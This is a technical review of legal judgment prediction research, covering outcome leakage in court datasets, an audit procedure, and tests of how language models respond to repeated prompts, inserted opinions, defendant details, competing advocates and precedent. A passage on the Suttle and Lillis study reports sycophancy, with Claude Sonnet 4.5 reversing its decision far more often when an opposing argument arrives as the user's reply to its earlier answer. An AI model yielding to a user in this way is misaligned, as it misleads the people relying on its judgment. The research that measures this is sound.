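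The way researchers built the Indian dataset explains how this happens. *LeSICiN* (Paul, Goyal and Ghosh, 2021) labelled each judgment with the sections cited anywhere in it and used a classifier to extract the facts from the same judgment. That classifier had an F1 score of 0.839, so some sentences from other parts of the judgment ended up among the facts. The facts of one test case end with "Both the contentions raised by counsel for the appellants fail." Paul and colleagues masked names to reduce demographic bias but left the section numbers in.

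Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a fixed character, because judgments cite provisions in many different ways and a more selective filter would miss some. This blunt method also removes dates, ages and sums of money, which they consider rarely important for this task, although a victim's age can determine which offence applies. It also leaves verbal clues in place. For example, the Strasbourg text refers to "the prohibition of discrimination", the title of Article 14, just before the article's number.

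The effect of masking the numbers is unknown because Pawar and colleagues report their model's scores only with masking (a macro-F1 of 35.5 on the Indian data and 76.3 on the Strasbourg data). They also don't say how many cases leaked. They compare these scores with published results for other models, whose inputs may have included the numbers.

*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the facts of 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases, which legal experts extracted by hand. Manual extraction should keep out stray sentences from the ruling, but the paper doesn't report a check for leaks either.

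Whether a section number in the text is a leak also depends on the user. A police officer who has just taken down a complaint needs help choosing the sections, so the text shouldn't contain them. A defence lawyer who takes on the case later can read them in the police report and wants to know which ones the court will uphold.

### What masking does to different models

Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, measured the effect of masking on simpler tasks. The models had to identify, for example, the type of court or the form of a document from published decisions in five countries. A keyword search for the names of the possible answers was right for 96% of Dutch documents, whereas always giving the same answer would be right for half. Ovcharov then masked the names and retested the same nine language models on the same documents. Across six tasks with leaks, accuracy fell significantly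 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Qwen3 32B dropped from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch documents, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within a percentage point of its original accuracy on five of the six tasks.

A text can leak the outcome without every model depending on the leak. When Ovcharov masked the names of French courts, the median model lost only 1.1 points, although the keyword search had been right 84% of the time. But a stable score doesn't prove that a model understands the law. The models that still recognised the Dutch documents relied on the name of the office that issues all documents of one kind. Ovcharov therefore treats accuracy after masking as an upper limit on what a model can do beyond looking up the answer.

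He also tested outcome prediction on French decisions, 93% of them from the court that Şulea and colleagues had studied. His models received only the facts section, and the best one was right 44% of the time. They weren't trained on labelled cases and chose from a different set of outcomes, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 44% and the earlier study's 97% suggests that much of the earlier score may have come from the wording of the rulings.

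### An audit for published judgments

These studies, together with the gaps in them, suggest a procedure that a researcher could follow with any collection of judgments.

1. Decide who will use the prediction and when, and write down what that person would know at the time. This settles whether a claim type or a section number counts as leakage.
2. Compare a sample of inputs with the full judgments and find out where each passage came from. Separate different types of document, since mixing them created the paragraph-number shortcut in Strasbourg. Delete anything the publisher added. In Ovcharov's Lithuanian data, a website header gave away the answer in all 1,000 documents.
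3. Calculate the score for always choosing the most common outcome. Then search the inputs for the name of each outcome in all its grammatical forms and, for statutes, for titles as well as numbers.
4. Train a word-count model and list its most heavily weighted phrases. Have at least two lawyers read them in context, without seeing the weights or outcomes, and judge whether someone could have written each one before the decision. They should also check a few hundred phrases from the rest of the vocabulary. If they find no leaks among 300 randomly chosen ones, the true share is probably below 1%.
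5. Mask the leaks in the test cases and have the same model predict both versions. Repeat this with equally common harmless phrases as a control. For each outcome, count how many predictions became wrong and how many became right, and allow for claims that come from the same judgment.
6. Retrain the model without the leaks, list its new top phrases and return to step 4. Stop when the lawyers find nothing more, and report the final score as an upper limit.
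7. If the model is a large language model, compare its accuracy on decisions from before and after its training data ends, because it may remember published cases. Ovcharov's nine models were all slightly less accurate on recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The two that could not have seen any decision from 2025 did no worse than the others, so he found no sign of memorisation.
8. Test the cleaned model on a small set of pending cases.

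## Large language models given altered facts and competing arguments

A large language model that works from a prompt has had little chance to learn one court's drafting habits, so it may avoid many of the shortcuts described so far. But the prompt can contain other distractions, such as bystanders' opinions and skilful advocacy, and the model's training data may include the judgment itself.

### Asking the same question twenty times

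A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so if its prediction changes after an edit, the edit is the cause. Language models are less predictable and can give conflicting answers to the same prompt. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often this happens.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented, so competent lawyers had already disagreed about each case. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and change the names because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions. They then asked each model 20 times which party should win, using identical text and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They called a model unstable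 on a question if any of the 20 answers differed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, was tested on 50 questions and was unstable on 14. The cause is uncertain because the models are proprietary, but different servers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

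One question concerned a Colorado law that denied criminal records to people who wanted them for advertising. In 20 runs each, GPT-4o gave its more common answer 12 times and Claude 11 times, while Gemini gave each answer 10 times. The case depended on whether the law restricted speech more than necessary, and the models answered this differently from run to run. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis.

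In a robustness test, the model is usually asked each question once before the edit and once after, so the relevant background rate is how often two runs disagree when nothing has been edited. If a model gives its usual answer with probability s, two runs disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). That is 9.5% for a question answered the same way 19 times out of 20, and 42% for one answered the same way 14 times out of 20. The percentages above count both questions as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions of the first kind, so a single repeat would change far fewer than 43 or 50% of their answers. Still, a researcher who edits 100 hard cases and sees ten predictions change cannot attribute the changes to the edits without knowing how many predictions would have changed anyway.

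GPT-4o agreed with the courts 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat the first two results as significantly better than chance, but their margin of error of about one point assumes that 20 answers to the same question are independent evidence. With 500 questions, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the models clearly differs from chance. This is understandable for cases that split the judges, and it also suggests that o1's summaries did not reveal the outcomes.

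### The weather and a law student's opinion

In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added sentences to Chinese criminal cases and checked whether models still chose the right charge. Each question offered the correct charge and three others that lawyers easily confuse with it, which ten law graduate students helped choose. In one example, a factory worker breaks safety rules and a conveyor belt catches fire. The correct charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and arson is a tempting wrong answer.

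An altered version of this case ends with the sentence "A law student thought that the perpetrator committed arson." Other versions add that a pupil thought so, that the perpetrator had previously committed arson, or that it was a fine day. The charge should stay the same in every version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 3,323 cases.

| Model | Unaltered | Fine day | Earlier similar crime | Pupil's opinion | Law student's opinion |
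|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui (specialised in law) | 84.9 | 84.6 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 77.7 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 64.5 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 73.4 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3, tuned for Chinese | 67.9 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 42.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |

Hu and colleagues don't report repeating the unaltered questions, but the weather sentence is a reasonable substitute. It changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.3 points, so an extra sentence alone has little effect. A pupil's opinion lowered every model's accuracy by at least six points, and Llama 3's by more than 25. The opinion of a lawyer or a judge usually lowered accuracy further, and Farui fell to 55.5% in one of these two conditions. It is unclear which, because the labels "lawyer" and "judge" appear to be swapped in the list of inserted sentences.

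Hu and colleagues conclude that Farui, the legal model, was more robust than the general models. That holds for many of the edits, but Baichuan2, a general model, lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Farui under every kind of opinion.

Neither a pupil's opinion nor a judge's is a legal reason, but a judge's would be good evidence of how the case ended, much like the leaked phrases in the tribunal summaries. A model that follows the judge's opinion may be treating the question as a prediction task and using the best clue available.

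Another of their edits, which appended the legal elements of a similar crime to the facts, lowered accuracy by as much as 25 points. This edit is harder to defend as a test because it may change the right charge, for example if the facts now state that the defendant had the intention required for arson. An and colleagues made additions of this kind, such as a knife in a snatching case, because they expected a different charge. Asking the models to reason step by step through the elements did little to reduce the loss in accuracy. Adding two solved cases to the prompt cut Baichuan2's relative loss from 31% to 3% but raised Farui's from 12% to 27%.

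### The defendant's looks and money

Dai and Lin, in *JUDICIOUS*, altered the description of the defendant instead. They started with 550 cases covering 11 charges. Of these cases, 55 were real, and language models wrote the rest from real examples. They then made 13 versions of each case by adding details of the defendant's age, gender, sexual orientation, wealth or appearance. In the "poor" version of a theft case, for example, a flood last year destroyed the defendant's home and crops. In the "rich" version, the defendant has several successful businesses and takes extravagant trips abroad.

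Dai and Lin tested six models with 6 to 13 billion parameters: ChatGLM3, ChatGLM4, a Chinese version of Llama 2, and the legal models DISC-LawLLM, Lawyer LLaMA and HanFei. They evaluated only the predicted charges, because most of the models predicted law articles and prison terms so poorly. This makes the test easier to pass, since a defendant's poverty seems more likely to affect the sentence than the charge.

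In 77 of the 78 comparisons, the share of correct charges changed by no more than four points. The exception was Lawyer LLaMA, whose share fell by 57 points when the text described the defendant as pretty. Dai and Lin conclude that sensitive details bias the models' convictions, although they also call the differences in correct charges negligible. Lawyer LLaMA's drop may not reflect a bias about looks, because the model could have stopped naming usable charges. Dai and Lin's severity measure counts a missing or invented charge as lenient, so that failure would also produce a score like the 0.96 out of 1 that Lawyer LLaMA received on these cases.

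The results for the Chinese Llama 2 show why the repeat control matters. Its share of correct charges hardly changed, but its answers to the original and altered cases agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.16 and 0.27. Many answers must have changed, with gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelling out. The added details may have caused these changes, or the model may have been answering almost at random even without them. Dai and Lin report no repeated runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

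### Better and worse advocates

A court has to consider the parties' arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of those arguments affects a model's decision. Suttle is a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and Lillis is a computer scientist at University College Dublin.

The study used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side. The two arguments always came from different advocates. This produced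 about 24,000 decisions.

Because the researchers drew the arguments at random, each advocate should win about half the time before a judge who is indifferent to their quality. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 trials out of 100, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

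Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20. With roughly 100 trials per pair, a judge unaffected by the choice of advocate would still score about 0.04 by chance, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. Every judge scored above that, so the choice of advocate affected all of them.

The table shows six of the judges. The second column gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. For the third, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between those two advocates with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The fourth is an estimate of how often two identical runs would disagree, based on how consistently each model decided the cases when given no arguments. All figures are percentages.

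| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Decision changes with order | Two identical runs disagree | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the second column) | 67 | 11 | 8–15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72 | 17 | 7–13 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73 | 18 | 3–6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek Chat 3.1 | 90 | 16 | 8–15 | 76 |
| Magistral Small | 72 | 38 | 29–41 | 86 |
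| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 28–40 | 82 |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments matters beyond ordinary instability for almost all the models. This is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but not for Gemini and Magistral, because two identical runs of those models might disagree just as often. Suttle and Lillis compare the reversals with the share of uncommon answers, which understates how often two runs differ. Repeating the exact prompts, arguments included, would be a better control. In the Chinese civil cases studied by Liu and colleagues, listing the defendant's evidence last made Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more likely to reject every claim.

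With GPT-5 nano as judge, the better advocate won only 63% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, apparently because this small model could not tell which of two competing arguments was better. It changed its decision in 58% of the trials with reversed order, close to the 50% expected by chance. The last column shows how often each model switched sides when it first decided a case without arguments and then received a GPT-5.1 argument for the other side only. GPT-5 nano switched 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, switched only 7% of the time, apparently because it relied on its own assessment of the case.

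The format of the exchange also strongly affected the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it was given the opposing argument alone, but in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer, followed by the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Having two opposing parties largely removes the problem, since the model cannot agree with both.

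### When a judge should be persuaded

The right to be heard would mean little if nothing a party said could change the decision, so Suttle and Lillis don't treat zero persuadability as the ideal. They distinguish between an advocate who raises a point the judge had not considered, which may well improve the decision, and one who presents the same information more convincingly. If the second kind of advantage decides cases, the party with the better writer wins regardless of the merits.

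The experiments gave some evidence that content matters. An advocate model that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often against the same model without them in all eight comparisons, though only one of the differences was significant by itself. But giving every advocate the real arguments barely narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 best. The judge models consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the judge models seem to respond to something these graduates did not value.

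Replacing one advocate with another changes both substance and style, so a 73% win rate for the stronger one could be good or bad. A cleaner experiment would vary them separately. Rewriting an argument in plainer prose while keeping its points would be an invariance test, and adding a decisive precedent while keeping the style would be a directional test. Suttle and Lillis also had no human judges for comparison, so good advocacy may sway real judges just as much.

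### A remorseful defendant and a precedent

Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran do include human judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the appeal, a senior officer had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

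Some participants received a precedent that did not require this, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that did, which supported reversal. Separately, the defendant was described as either regretting the violence and later working for reconciliation, or showing no remorse and ridiculing the tribunal. Only the precedent is supposed to matter legally, although Posner and Saran concede that remorse might arguably be relevant to intent.

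GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages of decisions upholding the conviction are below, calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100 | 40 | 91 |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80 | 83 | 60 |
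| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant when the precedent supported conviction, and they showed no sign of following the precedent. GPT-4o and the students followed it to some extent and were not significantly affected by sympathy. Posner and Saran call this behavior formalist. Formalism is the view that judges should apply only the legal rules. They contrast it with legal realism, which holds that judges do, and perhaps should, also respond to morality and policy.

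GPT-4o was only moderately formalist, though. Even when the precedent favored reversal, it upheld the conviction in about three quarters of its runs. Posner and Saran suspect the model generally tends to affirm, since appeal courts usually do. If they are right, it was partly relying on a base rate, a simple shortcut. But upholding the conviction was not strictly an error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

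Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-4o had been given summaries of the long trial judgment and the precedent, and no model given summaries showed a sympathy effect. Of the eight set-ups given every document in full, three favoured the sympathetic defendant and one favoured the unsympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the materials, which places the cues only in the agreed facts and the briefs. GPT-4o received those unaltered. Gemini 3 Pro received the full documents, followed the precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

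### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

The second experiment uses a more ordinary dispute. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

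Wyoming judges must follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota judges must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived. If the friends lived in Kansas and crashed in Nebraska, Parker would receive $750,000 in a Wyoming court and $250,000 in a South Dakota one. The experimenters also made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, for example by describing one as a paramedic and the other as a drug dealer.

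GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges chose it in 32 of 61 cases (52%). The relative sympathy of the parties had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

| Legal test | Expected result | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Rule | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
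| Standard | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

The judges followed the rule in 10 of 13 cases and the standard in 22 of 48. They seem to have avoided the cap where they could, and the standard gave them more room to do so. But only 13 judges worked under the rule, and the two tests also differ in content. One is based on the place of the accident and the other on the parties' home, so the gap may not come from the difference between a rule and a standard.

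Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 92%, GPT-4o with 90%, o4-mini with 79% and Llama 4 Maverick with 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 got every case under the standard right and every case under the rule wrong, which means it always applied the law of the parties' home state. If the experiment had used only South Dakota, this habit would have looked like perfect legal reasoning.

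GPT-5 was robust in both respects here, since its answer changed with the court and the place of the accident but not with the parties' personal circumstances. None of the trained classifiers in the earlier sections came close to this. However, the 200 runs cover eight variants of a single dispute, and the prompt included the relevant authorities and briefs that identified the issue. In the inheritance and guarantee cases in China, models from 2026 sometimes still chose the wrong version of a statute when they had to work out for themselves which law applied.

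### Strict adherence to the law

Posner and Saran doubt their own answer key for South Dakota. The standard lists several contacts to weigh, including the place of the injury, the place of the conduct and the centre of the parties' relationship. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, although both parties lived in Nebraska. Posner and Saran are not sure that this was wrong. If it wasn't, GPT-5's perfect score under the standard partly measures agreement with the experimenters. Twenty-five identical answers can also hide how close a question is. The unstable models' varying answers in the appeals experiment revealed some of that uncertainty, but only to someone who asked repeatedly.

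In a dispute over which state's law applies, an invariance test should require a model to ignore that a party deals drugs. Whether the model should also ignore that a rule produces an unjust result is more controversial. Some judges may have thought it wrong to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and legal realists would defend a judge who used the flexibility of the standard to prevent that. If the realists are right about a judge's job, a model that never uses this flexibility to prevent injustice fails at part of it.

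In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and students are not better judges than professionals. But students may be worse at most of what judges do and still apply a precedent more faithfully in a written exercise. The professionals had only an hour, and three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their decisions.

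Strict adherence to formal law is a weakness in forecasting. GPT-5 always chose the formally expected law, so it would have correctly predicted only 52% of these 61 judges' decisions. Always predicting "no cap" would have been right for 42 of them, or 69%. Parker's lawyer, deciding whether to accept a settlement, would do better with that guess than with the model's correct legal analysis.

### Remembering the judgment

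Courts publish many of their judgments, so a language model may have been trained on the case it is asked to decide. It could then recall the outcome instead of working it out. This leakage comes through the model's training rather than the prompt, and it is a shortcut because it fails on new cases. Masking phrases in the prompt may not prevent it, since unusual facts can identify a case without any names.

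Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names to reduce the risk that models would recall the results, and the near-chance accuracy of all three models suggests that they did not. The war crimes appeal closely follows the case of Momčilo Perišić, whose conviction the tribunal overturned in 2013. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 87% of its runs, so it doesn't seem to have relied on memory of the real outcome.

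In the accident case, the materials might have conflicted with what GPT-5 had learned in training, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the original experiment. When Posner and Saran gave it the materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it said yes, which matches the materials. It could not continue the text of the 2019 decision from its opening or fill in missing words. It also could not identify the study that the materials came from, and sometimes attributed it to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. However, the tests with the 2019 decision mainly detect word-for-word memory, and a model can learn the outcome of a case without being able to reproduce the judgment.

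A more direct check compares a model's accuracy on decisions from before and after its training data end. Lower accuracy on the later decisions could be a sign that the model memorised earlier ones, but the later decisions may also be harder, for instance because the law has changed. Testing two models with different cutoffs helps to separate these explanations. Suppose both models are right on 75% of decisions from 2022, but on decisions from 2024, the model whose data end in 2023 scores 66% and the one whose data end in 2025 scores 74%. The 2024 decisions are then not much harder in themselves, and most of the first model's drop is probably because it could not have memorised them.

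Ovcharov's comparison of this kind showed no sign of memorisation. However, most of his tasks involved identifying courts and document types, and remembering a particular judgment helps less with those than with predicting who won.

A cutoff date offers less protection if the model can search the web, because it may find the judgment. The model's training data may also include a lower court's decision or press coverage of the dispute, though a lawyer forecasting an appeal would have that information too. Pending cases have no judgment to remember or find, and they would also allow tests of newer systems. The most recent models in the experiments on advocacy and on judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the best models available at the end of 2026.

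## What expert validation costs and how far experts agree

Nearly every test described so far relied on lawyers. They sorted words for the Strasbourg models, checked the altered cases in LJPCheck and marked leaked outcomes in tribunal summaries. Their time is scarce, which limits how many cases researchers can test. They also often disagree, so a result based on one expert's answers is less reliable.

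### The jobs and their price

Sorting suspicious words takes the least time, because the expert needs a good sense of how the court reasons but doesn't have to read any cases. Checking an altered case takes longer, because the reviewer has to read it and know the rule that the edit should trigger. An expert predicting an outcome has to read and weigh the whole text, and one marking a rationale also has to make a decision about every paragraph, sentence or word.

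Researchers seldom report how many hours their experts worked. The largest project is PredEx, which Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*. Between April 2022 and October 2023, ten law students marked the reasons for the decision in about 16,000 Indian judgments. Each student was supposed to mark about 30 judgments a week, but the total implies an average of roughly 20. If each judgment took half an hour, which is only a guess, the work took 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Experts rated model-written explanations for only 50 of these cases.

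Student labour is fairly cheap. Nine master's candidates in law worked on *LexGenius* (2025), a benchmark of legal ability, for $15 an hour. For *Gavel* (2026), a test of how well models summarise long cases, four undergraduates earned $18 an hour and about $3,000 in total, enough for about 170 hours. They needed no formal legal training because they only had to find listed items, such as a settlement, in summaries written for lay readers. A former court lawyer presumably costs far more, but the Strasbourg studies don't show how much because most of their experts were co-authors.

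### Six sets of expert rationales

In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) released the 50 cases that Santosh and colleagues later reused for three of their four tasks. One legal expert read the facts, decided which of Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6 the applicant should have invoked, and marked the paragraphs that clearly pointed to them. Measured against the real allegations, his choices had a micro-F1 of 92.3, compared with 87.6 for the best model. Some of his errors were articles that the facts supported but that an applicant's lawyer might have left out for lack of proof.

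Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, gave 56 cases from the Indian Supreme Court to five experts from a group made up of a law professor and his students. Each expert predicted the result and ranked the sentences that explained it. Xu, Staufer and colleagues (2023), in *VECHR*, studied which kind of vulnerability, such as detention or seeking asylum, the Strasbourg court relied on in its reasoning. An expert marked the words that indicated the kind of vulnerability in 40 cases.

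| Dataset | Cases | Annotators | What they marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and colleagues | 50 | One expert | Paragraphs supporting an allegation |
| Santosh and colleagues | 50 | One expert | Paragraphs pointing to a violation |
| Malik and colleagues | 56 | Five per case | Sentences explaining the predicted result |
| Xu and colleagues | 40 | One expert | Words indicating a type of vulnerability |
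| *From Dissonance to Insights* | 40 | Two per case | Words supporting the predicted result, by article |
| Nigam and colleagues | 15,222 | One student per case | Passages giving the judge's reasons |

PredEx could grow so large partly because its students had an easier task, which was to extract the judge's stated reasons rather than form their own view. But only one student worked on each case, so there is no measure of how often two students would have chosen the same passages.

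The Strasbourg datasets depend heavily on one expert, Ichim. She marked the cases for Santosh's group and for VECHR, and was one of the two annotators for *From Dissonance to Insights*. If her view of what matters is unusual, a model that seems well aligned with legal expertise on all three datasets may only be well aligned with her. Santosh and colleagues did not ask her to predict outcomes because she already knew many of the decisions. But an expert who remembers a judgment may also mark the facts the court relied on, which would leak information about the judgment into the annotations.

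New work still uses these small sets. *Vichara* (2026) tests its system for Indian appeals on the same 56 cases from 2021 and on PredEx.

### Agreement on results and on reasons

The five Indian experts predicted between 89% and 98% of the results correctly. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.82. They had an advantage because Malik and colleagues removed only the end of each judgment, where the court states its decision, and left in most of the court's reasoning.

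The experts' explanations differed more. Three experts covered both the substantive law and procedural points such as a lower court's jurisdiction, while the other two often gave only the minimum needed to reach the result. The highest overlap between two experts was 0.91, measured as the length of the text they both selected divided by the length of the shorter selection. This pair included one of the brief annotators and one of the thorough ones, so the brief selection lay almost entirely inside the longer one, and the two disagreed mainly about how much to include.

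*From Dissonance to Insights* examines such disagreement most closely. Its annotators were Ichim, a former case lawyer at the Strasbourg court, and Isabella Risini, a law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. The researchers sampled 50 cases from 2019 to 2022 and used ten to develop the guidelines with the experts. The other 40 gave 76 pairs, each made up of a case and an article allegedly violated in it. For each pair, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Earlier Strasbourg projects had asked experts only to mark passages supporting a violation or an allegation, even if they would have decided the case the other way.

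The researchers measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the experts agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how much each marked. The average case had 2,764 words, and Ichim marked 485 of them per article and Risini 373. Two people marking that many words at random would agree on 73.7% of the text, mostly because both would leave most of it unmarked. If the experts agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.800 − 0.737) ÷ (1 − 0.737), or 0.24.

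The mean kappa was 0.24. At these average lengths, that means both experts marked about 150 of the same words, less than a third of Ichim's selection and about two fifths of Risini's. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted common function words as unmarked. Kappa was above 0.4 for only 13 of the 76 pairs and below zero for three.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The guidelines told the experts to mark a repeated fact only once unless the repetition itself mattered. If the national courts gave the same reason for detention five times, the experts could choose the same fact but highlight different instances of it, and their highlights would not overlap.

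### Why the two experts disagreed

The researchers considered causes of disagreement in the data, such as ambiguous law, a confusing narrative or missing context, and in the annotators, such as personal views. They then tested whether seven measurable features were associated with higher or lower agreement.

| Feature | Agreement between the experts |
|---|---|
| The court's database omits the allegation | Lower |
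| The allegation concerns Article 6 | Lower |
| The facts have more paragraphs | Lower |
| The judges were divided | Higher |
| The experts predicted different outcomes | Higher |
| The court listed the judgment as a key case | No clear difference |
| The experts differed in whether they knew the case | No clear difference |

The first two features had mean kappas of 0.15 or less, compared with at least 0.26 for the remaining pairs. The database often records only the main allegation, and its entries were incomplete for about a quarter of the 50 cases. The researchers corrected the list by hand but did not tell the experts which allegations were secondary. Article 6 covers many separate rights, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had invoked, so two experts may have been answering different questions. More precise instructions could remove part of the disagreement. The facts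 may also contain little about secondary complaints, leaving more room for differences in marking. Ichim found nothing relevant to mark for six of the pairs.

The gaps in the database also affect benchmarks that take their list of allegations from it, because a model can lose points for correctly naming an article that the applicant invoked.

Surprisingly, agreement was higher when the experts predicted different outcomes, with a mean kappa of 0.34 for these pairs and about 0.22 for the others. The experts explained that they had picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. The paper's description of its coding would reverse this finding, because it defines a value of 1 as equal predictions. But the averages imply that only about a dozen of the 76 pairs had this value, and two specialists are unlikely to have agreed on so few outcomes, so the researchers' interpretation is probably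 right.

For divided courts, they suggest that the law had settled by the time of annotation. That is doubtful, because the oldest cases were only about four years old. A dispute between judges may instead draw attention to the few facts the case depends on. All seven comparisons also treat pairs from the same case as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### One expert's marks as the truth

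Ichim's and Risini's marks agreed with an average kappa of only 0.24. The six models in *From Dissonance to Insights* scored 0.11 to 0.12 against Ichim and 0.09 to 0.10 against Risini, nearly half the agreement between the two specialists. This makes the models' low alignment scores look somewhat less damning, although those scores all depend on integrated gradients, which may not identify what a model really uses. Giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions, raising F1 by three to nine points, but their agreement with the experts' choice of passages rose by less than 0.005 kappa.

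One expert's marks are therefore a poor basis for stating what share of a model's reasons are correct. They are more useful for comparing two models, as long as the expert's habits don't favour one of them. Ichim's habits might do so in the yes-or-no task of Santosh and colleagues, because she chose both the words to hide and the paragraphs that counted as relevant. On the other tasks, a different expert marked the paragraphs, and the method still scored three to four points higher than the model without paragraph numbers. That gain is better evidence for the method than the gain measured against Ichim's own marks.

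Passages that neither expert marked may be more useful for invariance tests than passages that one of them marked. Based on the average lengths above, these unmarked passages make up about three quarters of the text. Editing them is less likely to change anything legally relevant, though someone would still have to check that they do not repeat a relevant fact.

### How many cases are enough?

On the validation set of the yes-or-no task, the full method of Santosh and colleagues scored 2.61 points higher on agreement with Ichim's paragraphs than the model with only the numbers removed (p = 0.164). The calculation below estimates how many cases they would have needed to detect a gain of this size reliably.

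1. A paired t-test takes the difference between the two models' scores for each case and divides the mean difference by its standard error. With 25 cases, a two-sided p-value of 0.164 corresponds to t = 1.44.
2. The standard error is therefore 2.61 ÷ 1.44 = 1.81 points.
3. The standard deviation of the differences is 1.81 × √25, or about 9.1 points.
4. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of cases is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)² × (9.1 ÷ 2.61)², or 95. A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings it to about 97.

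With only 25 cases, a test would detect a true gain of 2.61 points less than a third of the time. The paper's appendix lists 25 cases per set, but the discussion of the results mentions 50. If 50 is correct, t is 1.41, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and the study would need about 200 cases. The true gain could also be smaller than the observed one, and detecting a gain half as large would require four times as many cases.

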